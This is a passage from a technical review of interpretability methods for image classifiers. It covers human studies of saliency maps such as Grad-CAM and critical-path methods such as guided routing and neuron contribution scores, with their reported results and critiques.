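Grad-CAM raised people's accuracy at predicting the network's answers by 21 points on the huskies, after they had studied only 15 pictures. The maps showed them that they could predict the answer for any new picture by looking at the background and ignoring the animal. This is a success for saliency maps, and it measured prediction, whereas the original husky experiment asked people whether they trusted the network. Colin and colleagues report an η² of 0.089 for the huskies and 0.042 for the leaves, but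 the F-values printed beside them imply about 0.22 and 0.11, so the effects may be larger than stated.

None of the methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect this is because a heat map shows where the evidence is but not what the network detected there. To test this, they used an automatic measure of visual similarity to compare the highlighted regions of the two classes. The maps helped less when these regions were more alike.

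The explanation is plausible, but it rests on three sets of pictures, and the only failure involves a single pair of foxes. The leaves also complicate it, because people learned something from the maps even though veins and leaf edges are fine details that a viewer has to identify within the bright region.

### Judging whether a label is right

Anyone who uses a classifier at work has to decide when to accept its answer. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested how well 320 members of the public made this decision with a ResNet-34 classifier. Participants saw an image with the network's label and confidence, and had to say whether the label was correct. Before each question, they read a definition of the class and saw three typical photographs of it.

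One group had no further help. A second group saw heat maps made from the classifier with Grad-CAM, and a third saw heat maps made with Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small part of the image that best preserves the class score. A fourth group saw maps from a separate program that marks the most prominent object in a picture and does not use the classifier. The last group saw three "nearest neighbours", the training images of the predicted class that most resembled the picture, as measured by the network's late-layer features. The image pool contained equal numbers of correctly labelled images, mislabelled images and images with tiny alterations designed to fool the network.

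| Extra help | Correct on ImageNet (%) | Correct on dog breeds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Object map, no classifier | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.08 | 57.20 |

Grad-CAM added 0.14 points on ImageNet. The nearest neighbours did significantly better, and one example shows why. The network labelled a bee eater "lorikeet" with 20% confidence. The heat map only highlighted the bird, but photographs of three lorikeets made it obvious that the plumage was wrong. For dog breeds, people did significantly worse with either Extremal Perturbation or the nearest neighbours than with no extra help, probably because most people can't tell one mountain dog from another even with photographs side by side.

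Heat maps appear more useful when results are weighted to match the original dataset's mix of easy and hard images, as Nguyen and colleagues did for unaltered images. On ImageNet, automatically accepting the network's label whenever its confidence was high enough gave an accuracy of 80.79%. People who saw the confidence score reached 84.79%, and people with heat maps did better, reaching up to 88.77%.

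This gain probably did not come from learning about the network. People shown the object maps, which contain no information about the network, also beat the network alone by at least about six points. People who saw Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation also tended to accept more labels, which raises the score in a realistic mix, where most labels are correct. With dog breeds, people shown heat maps did worse than the network's 81.14%, while those shown nearest neighbours did slightly better, at 82.88%.

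A follow-up with 11 machine-learning researchers is weak evidence that the result holds for experts, though it is often cited as showing this. The five who used Grad-CAM judged 68.00% of the labels correctly, and the six who used nearest neighbours judged 76.67% correctly. The gap is large, but a standard t-test on the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.09, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The experiment also had no group that worked without either aid, so it can't show whether Grad-CAM helped or hindered the researchers.

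In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) showed people one image with four candidate predictions, each with its own explanation, and asked them to pick the correct one. They left out the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations, and used bird species as well as ImageNet. Nearly 1,000 people took part, and the explanations came from Grad-CAM and three networks designed to be interpretable. As an example of how much people struggled, Kim and colleagues cite an accuracy of 40% on this task, compared with 25% for guessing. Later work that compares Grad-CAM with other maps describes Grad-CAM's HIVE results as better than chance.

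This design removes a bias that affects yes-or-no questions. When Kim and colleagues showed one prediction at a time, people found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE asks people to rate vague qualities on a fine-grained scale, which they do inconsistently. That criticism concerns networks that compare images with stored examples, and it hardly applies to the four-way task, which has a correct answer.

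### Finding a shortcut that nobody has mentioned

Developers often use saliency maps to look for shortcuts. People in the husky experiment found one without being told about it, but the background was present in every picture. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined harder cases in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks on radiographs of hands and knees and on dog photographs, after adding a cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training pictures of one class. They counted a network as dependent on the cue if adding it to pictures of other classes made the network assign more than 85% of them to the cue's class.

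In the automatic part of the study, the maps marked the tag on pictures that contained it. They were less reliable for the blur, which has no distinct outline. On pictures without the cue, the maps of a faulty network and a sound one were too similar to expose the fault conclusively. This matters in a hospital, because an engineer who doesn't suspect the tag has no reason to pick out tagged radiographs. Some maps also falsely suggested that a sound network relied on the cue.

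Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model. Some saw only the classifier's predictions. The rest also saw one of three explanations: SmoothGrad maps, the training images that most influenced a prediction, or TCAV scores, which measure how strongly a class depends on a concept chosen by the user. The researchers warned half of the groups about possible shortcuts. Only TCAV helped people detect the fault, and only when they had been warned and the cue was visible.

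So SmoothGrad failed even when people knew what to look for, although it had helped with the huskies. The tasks may explain this difference as much as the maps do. Colin and colleagues asked people to make a prediction about each new picture, while a recommendation also depends on how much a person minds the fault. The radiograph experiments had no human participants, so they show what information the maps contain but not what a radiologist would notice.

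*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score for comparing how well different kinds of explanation do this. An automatic monitor could use a measurable difference between the explanations of a faulty network and those of a sound one, but a person looking at one map at a time might still miss it.

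### Choosing between two models

Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, tested whether people do badly because the maps are poor. They included an "oracle", an artificial map that they designed to point to the right answer. They analysed results from 42 people with some machine-learning experience, about six in each of seven groups. One group saw no maps. The other six each saw one type of map (SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or oracle), either only with the 32 practice examples or also during the test.

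In the first task, participants compared two networks that were supposed to detect buses and trains. One was trained on correct labels. The other was trained on mislabelled pictures of cars, vans and trucks, so in effect it detected cars. For each of 12 pictures, participants chose the network more likely to be right. In the second task, they predicted whether blurring a large rectangle of a picture would change a network's answer.

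No type of map significantly improved people's performance on either task. On the first task, people without maps averaged 67.8%, and people who saw the oracle maps throughout averaged 75.6% (p = 0.249). The difference between the two networks' oracle maps always revealed the answer, yet people who saw them still got about a quarter of the questions wrong. People averaged 80.0% when they saw SmoothGrad maps only in practice and 48.9% when they also saw them during the test. The 48.9% average was close to significantly worse than the average without maps (p = 0.010, against a threshold of 0.0083 that Im and colleagues had lowered because they made several comparisons).

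The study is too small to rule out a useful effect, as its authors acknowledge. The margin of error on each average was about ten points, so the study could not have detected a gain the size of the one in Alqaraawi and colleagues' experiment. The oracle result is more informative about how people read maps, because participants interpreted the oracle in widely different ways even though its rules were simple.

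Im and colleagues also report that explanations helped people describe the networks, but this holds only for oracle maps in the first task. In that task, 41.7% of people with oracle maps mentioned that one network reacted to cars, against 16.7% without maps and 12.5% with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. In the second task, blurring never changed a negative answer. This useful pattern was noticed by 83.3% of people without maps, but only 33.3% with oracle maps and 12.5% with the ordinary maps. People who had maps during the test mostly described reading them one at a time, which may have kept them from noticing a pattern across the examples.

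### Automatic scores and human results

User studies are slow and expensive, so researchers would like to replace them with automatic scores. Colin and colleagues compared each method's usefulness to people with its score on a standard deletion test and found a weak, possibly negative relationship. On the husky and leaf images, some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful.

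Nguyen and colleagues tested three scores that measure how well a map overlaps with a box drawn around the object. The scores' correlation with people's accuracy was at most 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for every other combination of map and dataset. Low correlations make sense because a map can cover the object perfectly even when the label is wrong, which gives the viewer no reason to reject the label.

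In a preregistered experiment from April 2025, *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues divided 166 graduates in computing fields among Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and LIME, which switches sections of a picture on and off and shows the ones that matter most. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants studied three pictures with maps, estimated how often ResNet-50 classified pictures of that class correctly, and judged which of six more pictures it would get right.

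| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy (points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong judgements on single pictures | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Best on how many of seven automatic scores | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Grad-CAM was significantly better than LIME on both tasks, but better than guided backpropagation only at estimating accuracy. The differences are small, and because there was no group without maps, it is unknown whether any of the three methods was better than guessing without a map. Kares and colleagues had predicted that guided backpropagation would do best with users. Instead, it scored best on the automatic measures, which is a reason to doubt those measures, because its maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's weights.

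The study also tested whether people estimated accuracy better for classes whose maps had better scores. In seven of the 12 significant associations, they estimated it worse. Overlap with the object was one of the more promising scores, with a significant association in the expected direction for Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation. That fits poorly with the low correlations in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, but the two studies used different tasks, and 12 classes provide little evidence for either conclusion.

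### Ratings of trust and sufficiency

Many studies ask people what they think of the maps instead of giving them a task to do with them. For *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) recruited 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. The students rated plain gradient maps from three versions of a network. The first had ordinary training, and the second had adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to the image. The third combined adversarial training with a filter that blurs the feature maps.

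The students rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. The average rating for sufficient information rose from 2.08 for the ordinary network to 2.99 for the second and 3.33 for the third. The average for trust rose from 2.02 to 3.08 and 3.14. On both ratings, the ordinary and third networks differed by more than a standard deviation, and these differences are far larger than most effects in the prediction experiments.

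But the students trusted the less accurate networks more. On unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, the ordinary network was right 90.9% of the time and the third one 80.8%. On Fashion-MNIST, the other dataset in the study, the figures were 89.9% and 80.3%. The third network resists deliberate attacks far better, which would be a good reason to trust it in some settings, but the students couldn't have learned that from the maps. Their comments suggest that they liked maps that were clean and matched the object. Bhusal and colleagues reasonably present the ratings as evidence about perceived quality, but they didn't ask anyone to predict what the networks would do.

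A rating reflects at least how easy the map is to read and how well it agrees with what the viewer already believes. Someone who thinks a dog's face should matter will approve of a map that highlights the face, even if the network doesn't behave as they expect on the next photograph. Satisfaction can also stay the same when people predict the network better. Kares and colleagues found no significant differences in trust or satisfaction between their three groups, although one group predicted the network better. In HIVE, people wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate before they would choose it over one with explanations, even though those explanations had often failed to help them identify the correct prediction.

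Preference studies remain common. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) asked people to mark the parts of a painting they considered relevant to a label such as "convex mirror", and then to rank seven heat maps of it. The ranking shows which map best matches a viewer's idea of a convex mirror. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) used a question with a correct answer. Its 200 participants saw a heat map of a picture containing at least two objects and had to say which class the model was focusing on, without knowing the text used to produce the map. This is a fair test of whether a map is class-specific, but a map could pass it by highlighting whichever object someone names, even if the classifier would have labelled the picture differently.

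## Finding critical paths by pruning or by neuron contribution

VGG-16 has about 4,000 channels, so identifying the ones behind a decision requires a rule for selecting a few. One rule is pruning, which switches off as much of the network as possible without changing its prediction and treats what remains as the path. Another is to score every unit by its contribution to the prediction and keep the highest scorers. Researchers applied pruning to ImageNet classifiers in this way in 2018, but in 2021 Khakzar and colleagues showed that it can select units that played no part in the decision.

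### Guided routing

Wang, Su and colleagues, in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths* (2018), attach a gate to every channel of a trained network. A gate is a number λ ≥ 0 that multiplies the channel's whole feature map, so 0 switches the channel off and 1 leaves it as it was. Their method, distillation guided routing, looks for a new set of gates for each image by minimising

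−Σ_i p_i log q_i + γ Σ_k |λ_k|

Here p_i is the probability that the full network gives class i, and q_i is the probability that the gated network gives it. The first term grows as the two networks' answers move apart, and the second is a penalty on open gates. The true label does not appear anywhere, so the method looks for the path behind a wrong answer in the same way as for a right one. It has three steps:

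1. Set all gates to 1.
2. Take 30 steps of gradient descent with γ = 0.05, keeping every gate between 0 and 10.
3. Among the steps that left the predicted class unchanged, choose the gates with the lowest loss. If there are none, reset all gates to 1.

The channels whose gates are still above zero form the path. For VGG-16 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the path kept an average of 13.51% of the channels, or roughly 540. The network could therefore predict the same class without the other channels, which Khakzar and colleagues round to 87% of the total.

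Accuracy stays at 70.79% by design, because step 3 rejects any gates that change the prediction. A fairer check is how often the true class is among the five highest scores, which fell only from 89.99% to 88.54%. Two simpler methods, which repeatedly remove the 2% of weights or channels with the smallest values, had to stop with about 89% of the network still in place. Guided routing probably does better partly because a gate can exceed 1, which strengthens the remaining channels to make up for the removed ones. The path is therefore a part of the network with altered strengths.

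Wang and colleagues also removed the path's channels from the full network. Switching off the 1% with the largest gates, or 0.13% of all channels, lowered accuracy by 33.84%, which is strong evidence that those few channels matter. Removing the whole path brought accuracy close to zero, but this result is less informative because they did not compare it with removing equally many random channels. In the simpler method, removing about 11% of the channels, starting with the weakest, was enough to change the predicted class.

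The gates can help detect pictures that an attacker has altered imperceptibly so that the network assigns them to a different class. The gates for such a picture resemble those of the original picture in the early layers and those of the attacker's class in the late layers. Wang and colleagues trained a detector on this difference. With one training image per class, it ranked a random altered picture as more likely to be altered than a random unaltered one 90.5% of the time, compared with 84.7% reported for an earlier method. They tested only attacks aimed at a chosen class, because other attacks usually end in a class similar to the original, with similar gates.

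They also used the gates to sort pictures of a single class into groups. For the tench, a fish, one group showed the fish from the side and another showed anglers holding it. Online workers judged the grouping based on gates more consistent in 52% of comparisons, and the grouping based on the network's late-layer responses more consistent in 22%. This test measures how consistent the groups look, not whether people can predict the classifier's answers.

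### How pruning wakes up dead neurons

A small example shows what can go wrong. Take two neurons with the values a1 = a2 = 1, which feed two more:

b1 = ReLU(a1) = 1
b2 = ReLU(a2 − a1) = 0
output = b1 + b2 = 1

| | b1 | b2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a1 removed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a2 removed | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the original run, the whole output comes from a1 through b1, and b2 is inactive. Removing a1 activates b2, and the output is still 1. A search for the smallest part of the network that preserves the output could therefore keep either a1 and b1 or a2 and b2. Both pairs reproduce the output exactly, so the search does not favor the pair that the network actually used.

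The other pair, a2 and b2, is a backup. As long as the values are not negative, this network outputs the larger of a1 and a2, so a2 and b2 take over if a1 fails. Anyone who plans to edit the network should know about this backup, but it is the wrong explanation of how the network arrived at 1 on this image. Real networks appear to have many such backups. *ConceptFlow* (2025) removed chains of concept-related units from convolutional networks and found that accuracy hardly fell at first, which it attributes to other chains with similar content.

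Khakzar and colleagues argue that an active neuron in a ReLU network indicates that a feature is present, and a dead one that it is absent. If so, a path containing neurons that became active only during pruning would represent features that are not in the image. To show how severe this problem can be, they designed a pruning algorithm to fail. At each step, it removes the neuron that should affect the class score least, but it skips dead neurons, which an ordinary algorithm would remove first.

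They ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images until only 10% of the neurons remained. About 69% of those neurons had been dead in the original run, compared with about 8% for guided routing with its gates initialized to 1.

The 69% proves that the pruning objective accepts bad paths, but it is weak evidence against guided routing, which nobody designed to fail. The 8% is the relevant number, and it means that over nine tenths of the neurons in these paths had been active. Khakzar and colleagues accept that guided routing still roughly finds the critical neurons when the gates start at 1. With random starting values between 0 and 1, the paths drifted much further from the active neurons. Wang and colleagues had started at 1 without discussing why, so their method works as well as it does partly because of a setting that looked like a detail. (The two studies may also count differently,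 since Wang and colleagues gate whole channels and Khakzar and colleagues write their formulas for single units.)

Khakzar and colleagues also generated images that maximise the class score with only the path active. For a photograph of figs, with 2% of neurons kept, the paths they recommend produced recognisable figs. The pruned paths produced something like noise, again except for guided routing started at 1. These are a few illustrated cases, but they agree with the counts of dead neurons.

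This criticism does not undermine the detector of altered pictures. The detector only needs the gates to differ reliably between altered and unaltered pictures, whether or not they identify the path the network used.

Activation patching can run into a similar problem when it copies only part of a layer's state. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with three hidden units. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, the second affects the output but is always 0, and the third carries the input to the output. Suppose the output is 2·h2 + h3. An input of 1 gives the hidden values (1, 0, 1), and an input of 3 gives (3, 0, 3). Copying only the average of the first two units from the second run into the first raises that average from 0.5 to 1.5. Both units go up by 1, so the hidden values become (2, 1, 1) and the output becomes 3. This effect went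 through the second unit, which the network never uses, so the experiment only appears to have found where the network stores the input.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that such a patch in a language model reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 46.7%, while patching the whole block gave −8% on the same measure. It also mentions a reply by Wu and colleagues, who argue that such effects can still be meaningful.

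### Scoring neurons by their contribution

Khakzar and colleagues propose choosing neurons by what they contribute in the original run. They use two scores. The first estimates the marginal contribution, which is the change in the class score S when neuron j, with the value a_j, is set to zero:

c_j = |a_j · ∂S/∂a_j|

This assumes that the gradient stays the same all the way down to zero, and one run of the network is enough to compute it for every neuron. The second applies integrated gradients to neurons instead of pixels, with zero as the baseline:

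c_j = a_j · ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂a_j (αa) dα

They approximate the integral in 50 steps. Both formulas multiply by a_j, so a dead neuron always scores zero. Its Shapley value, the game-theoretic average that SHAP is based on and that integrated gradients approximates, is also zero, because setting a neuron to zero changes nothing if it is already zero. These results all assume that zero is the right baseline, but the dead unit in Network B is a case where it isn't.

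In the example above, both scores select the right pair. A ReLU at exactly zero passes no gradient by the usual convention, so a1 and b1 score 1, and a2 and b2 score 0. But the exact values that these scores approximate would not select that pair. Removing a1 leaves the output at 1, so its true marginal contribution is 0. The true Shapley value splits the credit equally between a1 and a2, because either can produce the output alone. The gradient identifies the neurons that actually produced the output only because it doesn't reflect that b2 would become active. The disagreement is as large as possible here because the example is an exact tie, but some disagreement can occur wherever a backup takes over.

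To form the path, Khakzar and colleagues rank the neurons of all layers together and keep the top 10%, or another chosen share. They justify comparing layers by completeness, meaning that the integrated-gradient scores in each layer add up to the difference between the class score and what it would be with that whole layer at zero. But a layer with more neurons divides its total among more of them, so its neurons will tend to rank lower. The ranking also doesn't check that the chosen neurons are connected, so it leaves open which of them pass information to which. Methods that select connections address this, and researchers have since applied them to vision transformers.

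### Turning the path back into a heat map

Khakzar and colleagues then use the path to find the parts of the picture that matter. They hold every neuron outside the path at the value it had on the original image, so that changing the pixels no longer affects it. Their heat map, the pathway gradient, is the gradient of the class score in this restricted network. Unlike a plain gradient map, it counts only routes through the chosen neurons.

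They support it with a result about linearity. A ReLU network is a linear function of the pixels as long as no neuron switches between dead and active. The distance from an image to the nearest switch is

r = min_j |z_j| / ‖∇z_j‖

where z_j is the value of neuron j before the ReLU and ∇z_j is its gradient with respect to the pixels. In the restricted network, all the neurons that can still react are active, so every z_j is above zero and r is too. The restricted network is therefore linear in some region around the image, and its gradient is constant there.

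This guarantee is modest because it gives no minimum size for the region. The full network also has such a region unless some neuron is at exactly zero. In the small example, if a1 and a2 are treated as the inputs and set to 1 and 0.9, the nearest switch is b2's, at a distance of 0.1/√2, or about 0.07. With only a1 and b1 in the path and b2 held at 0, the restricted network is linear up to a distance of 1. But if a2 rises to 1.5, the full network outputs 1.5 and the restricted one still outputs 1. The linear region grew because the restricted network leaves out b2's switch.

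The better argument for the method is that neurons are more sensible units than pixels. A single pixel barely affects the class score, whereas a neuron responds to a group of related pixels. Zero is also a more natural baseline for a neuron than black is for a pixel, because black can itself be evidence.

The heat maps did well in tests. On ResNet-50, they passed the randomisation test because they changed when Khakzar and colleagues scrambled the weights. The table gives some of the scores from two other tests. ROAR removes the most important pixels and retrains the network. The other test removes the least important pixels first and records how much the output changes. Each score is the area under a curve, and lower is better in both.

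| Heat map | ROAR, CIFAR-10 | ROAR, bird photographs | Least important first, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.728 | 0.269 | 0.046 |
| Integrated gradients on pixels | 0.741 | 0.242 | 0.041 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.584 | 0.096 | 0.009 |
| Pathway gradient (integrated gradients on neurons) | 0.574 | 0.099 | 0.010 |
| The same, smoothed | 0.524 | 0.090 | 0.009 |

Moving integrated gradients from pixels to neurons made a large difference. The pathway gradient performed about as well as Grad-CAM, and outperformed it under ROAR only after smoothing. Khakzar and colleagues suspect that ROAR favors smooth maps. The pathway gradient shows finer detail than Grad-CAM's coarse grid, which could help a viewer, but they did not test this with people.

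They also present these results as confirmation that the path contains the critical neurons. The results partly support the choice of neurons. A path that includes every neuron would give the plain gradient, which scored far worse, so restricting the path to high-contribution neurons must have improved the score.

But neither pixel test examines the path directly. As the paper's appendix notes, the path is used only to produce the heat map, and the test that removes the least important pixels then runs the original network. ROAR trains a new network, which may not have the same path. Wang and colleagues switched off the largest gates and recorded how the prediction changed, but this evaluation includes no such test of the chosen neurons.

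Khakzar and colleagues also did not compute pathway gradients for guided routing, because they considered it senseless for paths without critical information. Yet about 92% of the neurons in guided routing's paths had been active, so its heat maps might have scored well too. That would have shown that the tests could not distinguish a good path from a slightly wrong one. A comparison with the same number of randomly chosen active neurons would also have been useful.

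### Tests on the path itself

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) test paths more directly in *NPC*. They use layer-wise relevance propagation to divide the class score among the neurons of each layer, then add neurons to the path, most relevant first, until these account for a chosen proportion α of the score. A dead neuron passes nothing on, so it receives no relevance and stays out of the path. They then set either the neurons on the path or all the others to zero and count how many predictions change.

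| VGG-16 trained on | α | Share kept per layer | Changed without the path | Changed with only the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 17.9% | 100% | 0.1% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 0.7 | 41.1% | 99.3% | 12.5% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 0.9 | 65.9% | 99.9% | 13.2% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 1 | 98.8% | 99.8% | 0.2% |

The last column matters most, because removing any large part of a network would probably change its predictions. The CIFAR-10 result is impressive because the network kept almost all its predictions with over four fifths of its neurons set to zero. The dead neurons were among those held at zero, so pruning can't have activated them to produce these predictions.

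On the larger photographs, keeping only a path of 41% of the network changed one prediction in eight, and only a path of nearly the whole network preserved almost all predictions. Guided routing needed 13.51% of the channels of a VGG-16 trained on all 1,000 classes. The two studies differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but guided routing fits and rescales its gates for each image, which Xie and colleagues' rule can't do. This fitting may partly explain why guided routing's paths are so small. Xie and colleagues use their paths to measure how thoroughly a set of test images exercises a classifier, and report that the measure distinguishes test sets with more errors from sets with fewer.

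A path may also preserve one answer but lose other abilities of the network. *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) removed 90% of the neurons in the higher layers and kept those important for a single class, judged by their activations and gradients. The reduced networks recognised 98.6% of the pictures of their own class but also accepted 11.0% of the pictures from other classes. If ten classes were equally common, about half of the pictures that such a network accepts would belong to other classes.

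Even small changes to the picture can break the match. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, removed units one at a time as long as the class scores stayed within a tolerance on sampled images. They then checked the remaining circuits with a verifier, a program that can prove limits on a network's output, to see whether the tolerance held for every image close to the samples. It held for 46.5% of the circuits on CIFAR-10, 27.6% on traffic signs and 19.2% on handwritten digits. When they ran the verifier before accepting each removal, every circuit was guaranteed to pass, and the circuits were only slightly larger, averaging 19.2 filters instead of 16.5 on CIFAR-10. On the small networks they used, this took about 50 minutes per circuit instead of a quarter of a second.

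*Certified Circuits* (2026) instead gives guarantees about how much a circuit depends on the example dataset. It reports that certified circuits in a ResNet and a vision transformer are smaller than uncertified ones and work better on unfamiliar kinds of images.

However, checking that a path reproduces the network's output cannot show that it is the only path that does. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two inputs, x1 and x2, which can each be 0 or 1, and a network that always outputs x2. One of its units copies x2. A second unit copies x1, and a third outputs 1 only when exactly one of x1 and x2 is 1. Applying the same "exactly one is 1" rule to the second and third units also gives x2. The first unit and the other two therefore form separate paths, and both match the network on every possible input.

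Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, brought contribution scores to the newer architecture. A neuron in their study is one value inside an MLP block. Their method, Neuron Path, picks one neuron per layer, starting at the first layer and each time adding the neuron that most increases a joint score for the path so far:

score = Σ_n w_n · ∫₀¹ Σ_l ∂F/∂w_l (αw) dα

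Here the w_n are the chosen neurons' values and F is the probability of the correct class. The score multiplies each neuron's value by the gradients of all the others as well as its own, so it doesn't add up to the change in F and can't be the full contribution of the set, as the paper describes it. For ViT-L-32, the average score was 1.0086, but a probability can't change by more than 1.

The interventions are better evidence. Setting the chosen neurons to zero lowered the accuracy of ViT-B-16, which has 12 layers, by 2.40%, compared with 0.50% for an earlier path method. In MAE-B-16, a model of the same size with different pretraining, the same change lowered accuracy by 26.50%, so the twelve chosen neurons are clearly important in that model. The 2.40% drop suggests that most decisions in ViT-B-16 don't depend on the chosen path, although the paper calls its role vital. Doubling the neurons'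 values raised accuracy in all four models tested, but the method used the correct label to choose the neurons, so this doesn't show a way to improve the classifier on new pictures.

A path that passes every test is still only a list of unit numbers. Zhang and colleagues point out that someone has to assign meanings to the critical units before the path explains anything.

İrsoy and Alpaydın (2022), in *PathFinder*, look for meaning in groups of images instead of single neurons. In each layer, they cluster the images by the network's responses, and a path is the sequence of clusters that an image passes through. On handwritten digits, four paths covered 97.3% of the zeros and corresponded to four styles of writing. Only 0.14% of the zeros passed through a cluster that consisted mostly of sixes. A developer could use such rare paths to find unusual images worth checking. But the clusters describe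 the responses of a whole layer, and İrsoy and Alpaydın did not intervene in the network, so their paths don't identify which units caused the answer.

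## Tracing pixels forward and taking heat maps at every layer

Guided routing and contribution scores select units but don't show which part of the picture each unit responded to. In *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network*, Lyu, Pang and Wang (2024) follow every pixel forward through the network and record how strongly it reaches each feature map. They define a pathway as all the routes from one pixel to one feature map. They turn these pathways into a heat map and compare it directly with Grad-CAM.

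### Spreading a pixel through the network

Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained VGG-16 on small images. It reached 83% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 98% on MNIST.

A single pixel affects every position at which a filter covers it. With a one-dimensional filter (a, b, c), a pixel of value x adds c·x to the position on its left, b·x to its own position and a·x to the position on its right. The pixel therefore leaves a copy of the filter in reverse order. In two dimensions, this is the filter rotated by 180 degrees. The method uses the rotated filters as follows:

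1. At each convolutional layer, add 1 to every weight, spread the pixel's values through the rotated filters and add up the results over the incoming channels.
2. Set the result to zero wherever the network's own ReLU was inactive on this image.
3. At each pooling layer, keep only the positions that the network's pooling selected.
4. Optionally, set every channel to zero except those that are important for the classification.

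The strength of a pixel's pathway to a feature map is the sum of the pixel's values over the whole map. Pixels whose strongest pathways lead to the same feature map form a "part", such as the body of a car. The heat map shows the strength of each pixel's strongest pathway. Each image also gets a code of 5,696 numbers, one for every feature map in the 13 convolutional and five pooling layers. Each number is the share of the image that the map's part covers.

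The paper doesn't define which channels count as important in step 4, although its plots rank them by strength. If strength is the criterion, the method doesn't depend on a chosen class, so its heat maps are not class-specific, unlike Grad-CAM's.

### What adding 1 to every weight does

Lyu and colleagues add the 1 so that pathways grow stronger from layer to layer, but the 1 also hides most of the information in the weights. The following calculations are illustrations and don't come from the paper.

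A weight of 0.05 raises the next unit's value and a weight of −0.05 lowers it. The method adds 1 to each weight, making them 1.05 and 0.95, so both raise the value by nearly the same amount. Without the added 1, and as long as the masks stay fixed, the method would calculate each pixel's exact contribution to each feature map's total, which is the pixel's value multiplied by the gradient of that total.

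With the added 1, even the order of the pathways can be wrong. Suppose a pixel of value 1 reaches nine positions in each of two feature maps. Map A is active at all nine because of the surrounding pixels, and map B is active at only five.

| | Each weight | Active positions | Exact contribution | Pathway strength with 1 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | −0.05 | 9 | −0.45 | 8.55 |
| Map B | 0.05 | 5 | 0.25 | 5.25 |

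The stronger pathway leads to map A, although the pixel lowered A and raised B. The number of active positions determines the order, so much of what the network learned can affect the order only through the masks. The masks contain this information because they record which units responded to the image, but a unit can be active even if this pixel didn't help activate it.

The problem grows with depth. Suppose two pixels enter separate channels, with weights of 0.05 within a channel and −0.05 between channels. The pixels then have opposite effects at every layer. With 1 added to each weight, after three layers the first pixel has strengths of 4.0005 and 3.9995 in the two channels, and the second has the same values in reverse. The two pixels are practically indistinguishable at that point, and VGG-16 has ten more convolutional layers. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) analyses the same effect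 in heat-map methods that multiply long chains of non-negative weights. The result converges to a single pattern, and only its strength depends on the starting point.

This offers another explanation for one of Lyu and colleagues' main findings. In the deep layers, nearly all of an image's pixels had their strongest pathways to the same few feature maps, which Lyu and colleagues interpret as the network concentrating scattered information. The added 1 could cause much of this pattern by itself. Once all pixels have nearly the same strengths across channels, which channel ranks first depends on the masks, which are the same for every pixel.

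### Classes, attacks and rotated pictures

Lyu and colleagues report that pictures of the same class have more similar pathways than pictures of different classes. For six frog pictures, the largest part often belonged to the same feature map in some of the early layers. One of the parts the frog pictures shared was the background.

They also compared the codes of 60 correctly classified pictures, six from each CIFAR class. An analysis of variance, which tests whether classes differ by more than the pictures within them, gave F = 2.98, above the threshold of 2.08. This implies that class accounts for about 35% of the variation, but with ten groups of six, chance alone would produce about 15%. The paper doesn't explain how it reduced 5,696 numbers per picture to one F-value. Some difference between classes is expected anyway, because the masks come from the responses the network uses to tell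 the classes apart.

To test adversarial images, Lyu and colleagues assembled 400 groups of three pictures. One group, for example, contained a deer, the same deer with slight changes that made the network answer "airplane", and a real airplane. The altered pictures had codes further from those of the real target pictures than the unaltered pictures did. The F statistic for the difference between the three types was 98.7, well above the threshold of 3.0.

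Such a consistent difference might help detect attacks, but Lyu and colleagues didn't build a detector or measure false alarms. The difference also conflicts with their description of the deer example, in which the altered picture's pathways gradually approach those of the airplane. Wang and colleagues' gates did move towards the attacker's class in the late layers. Both observations could be true if the distance over all 5,696 numbers mostly reflects other layers.

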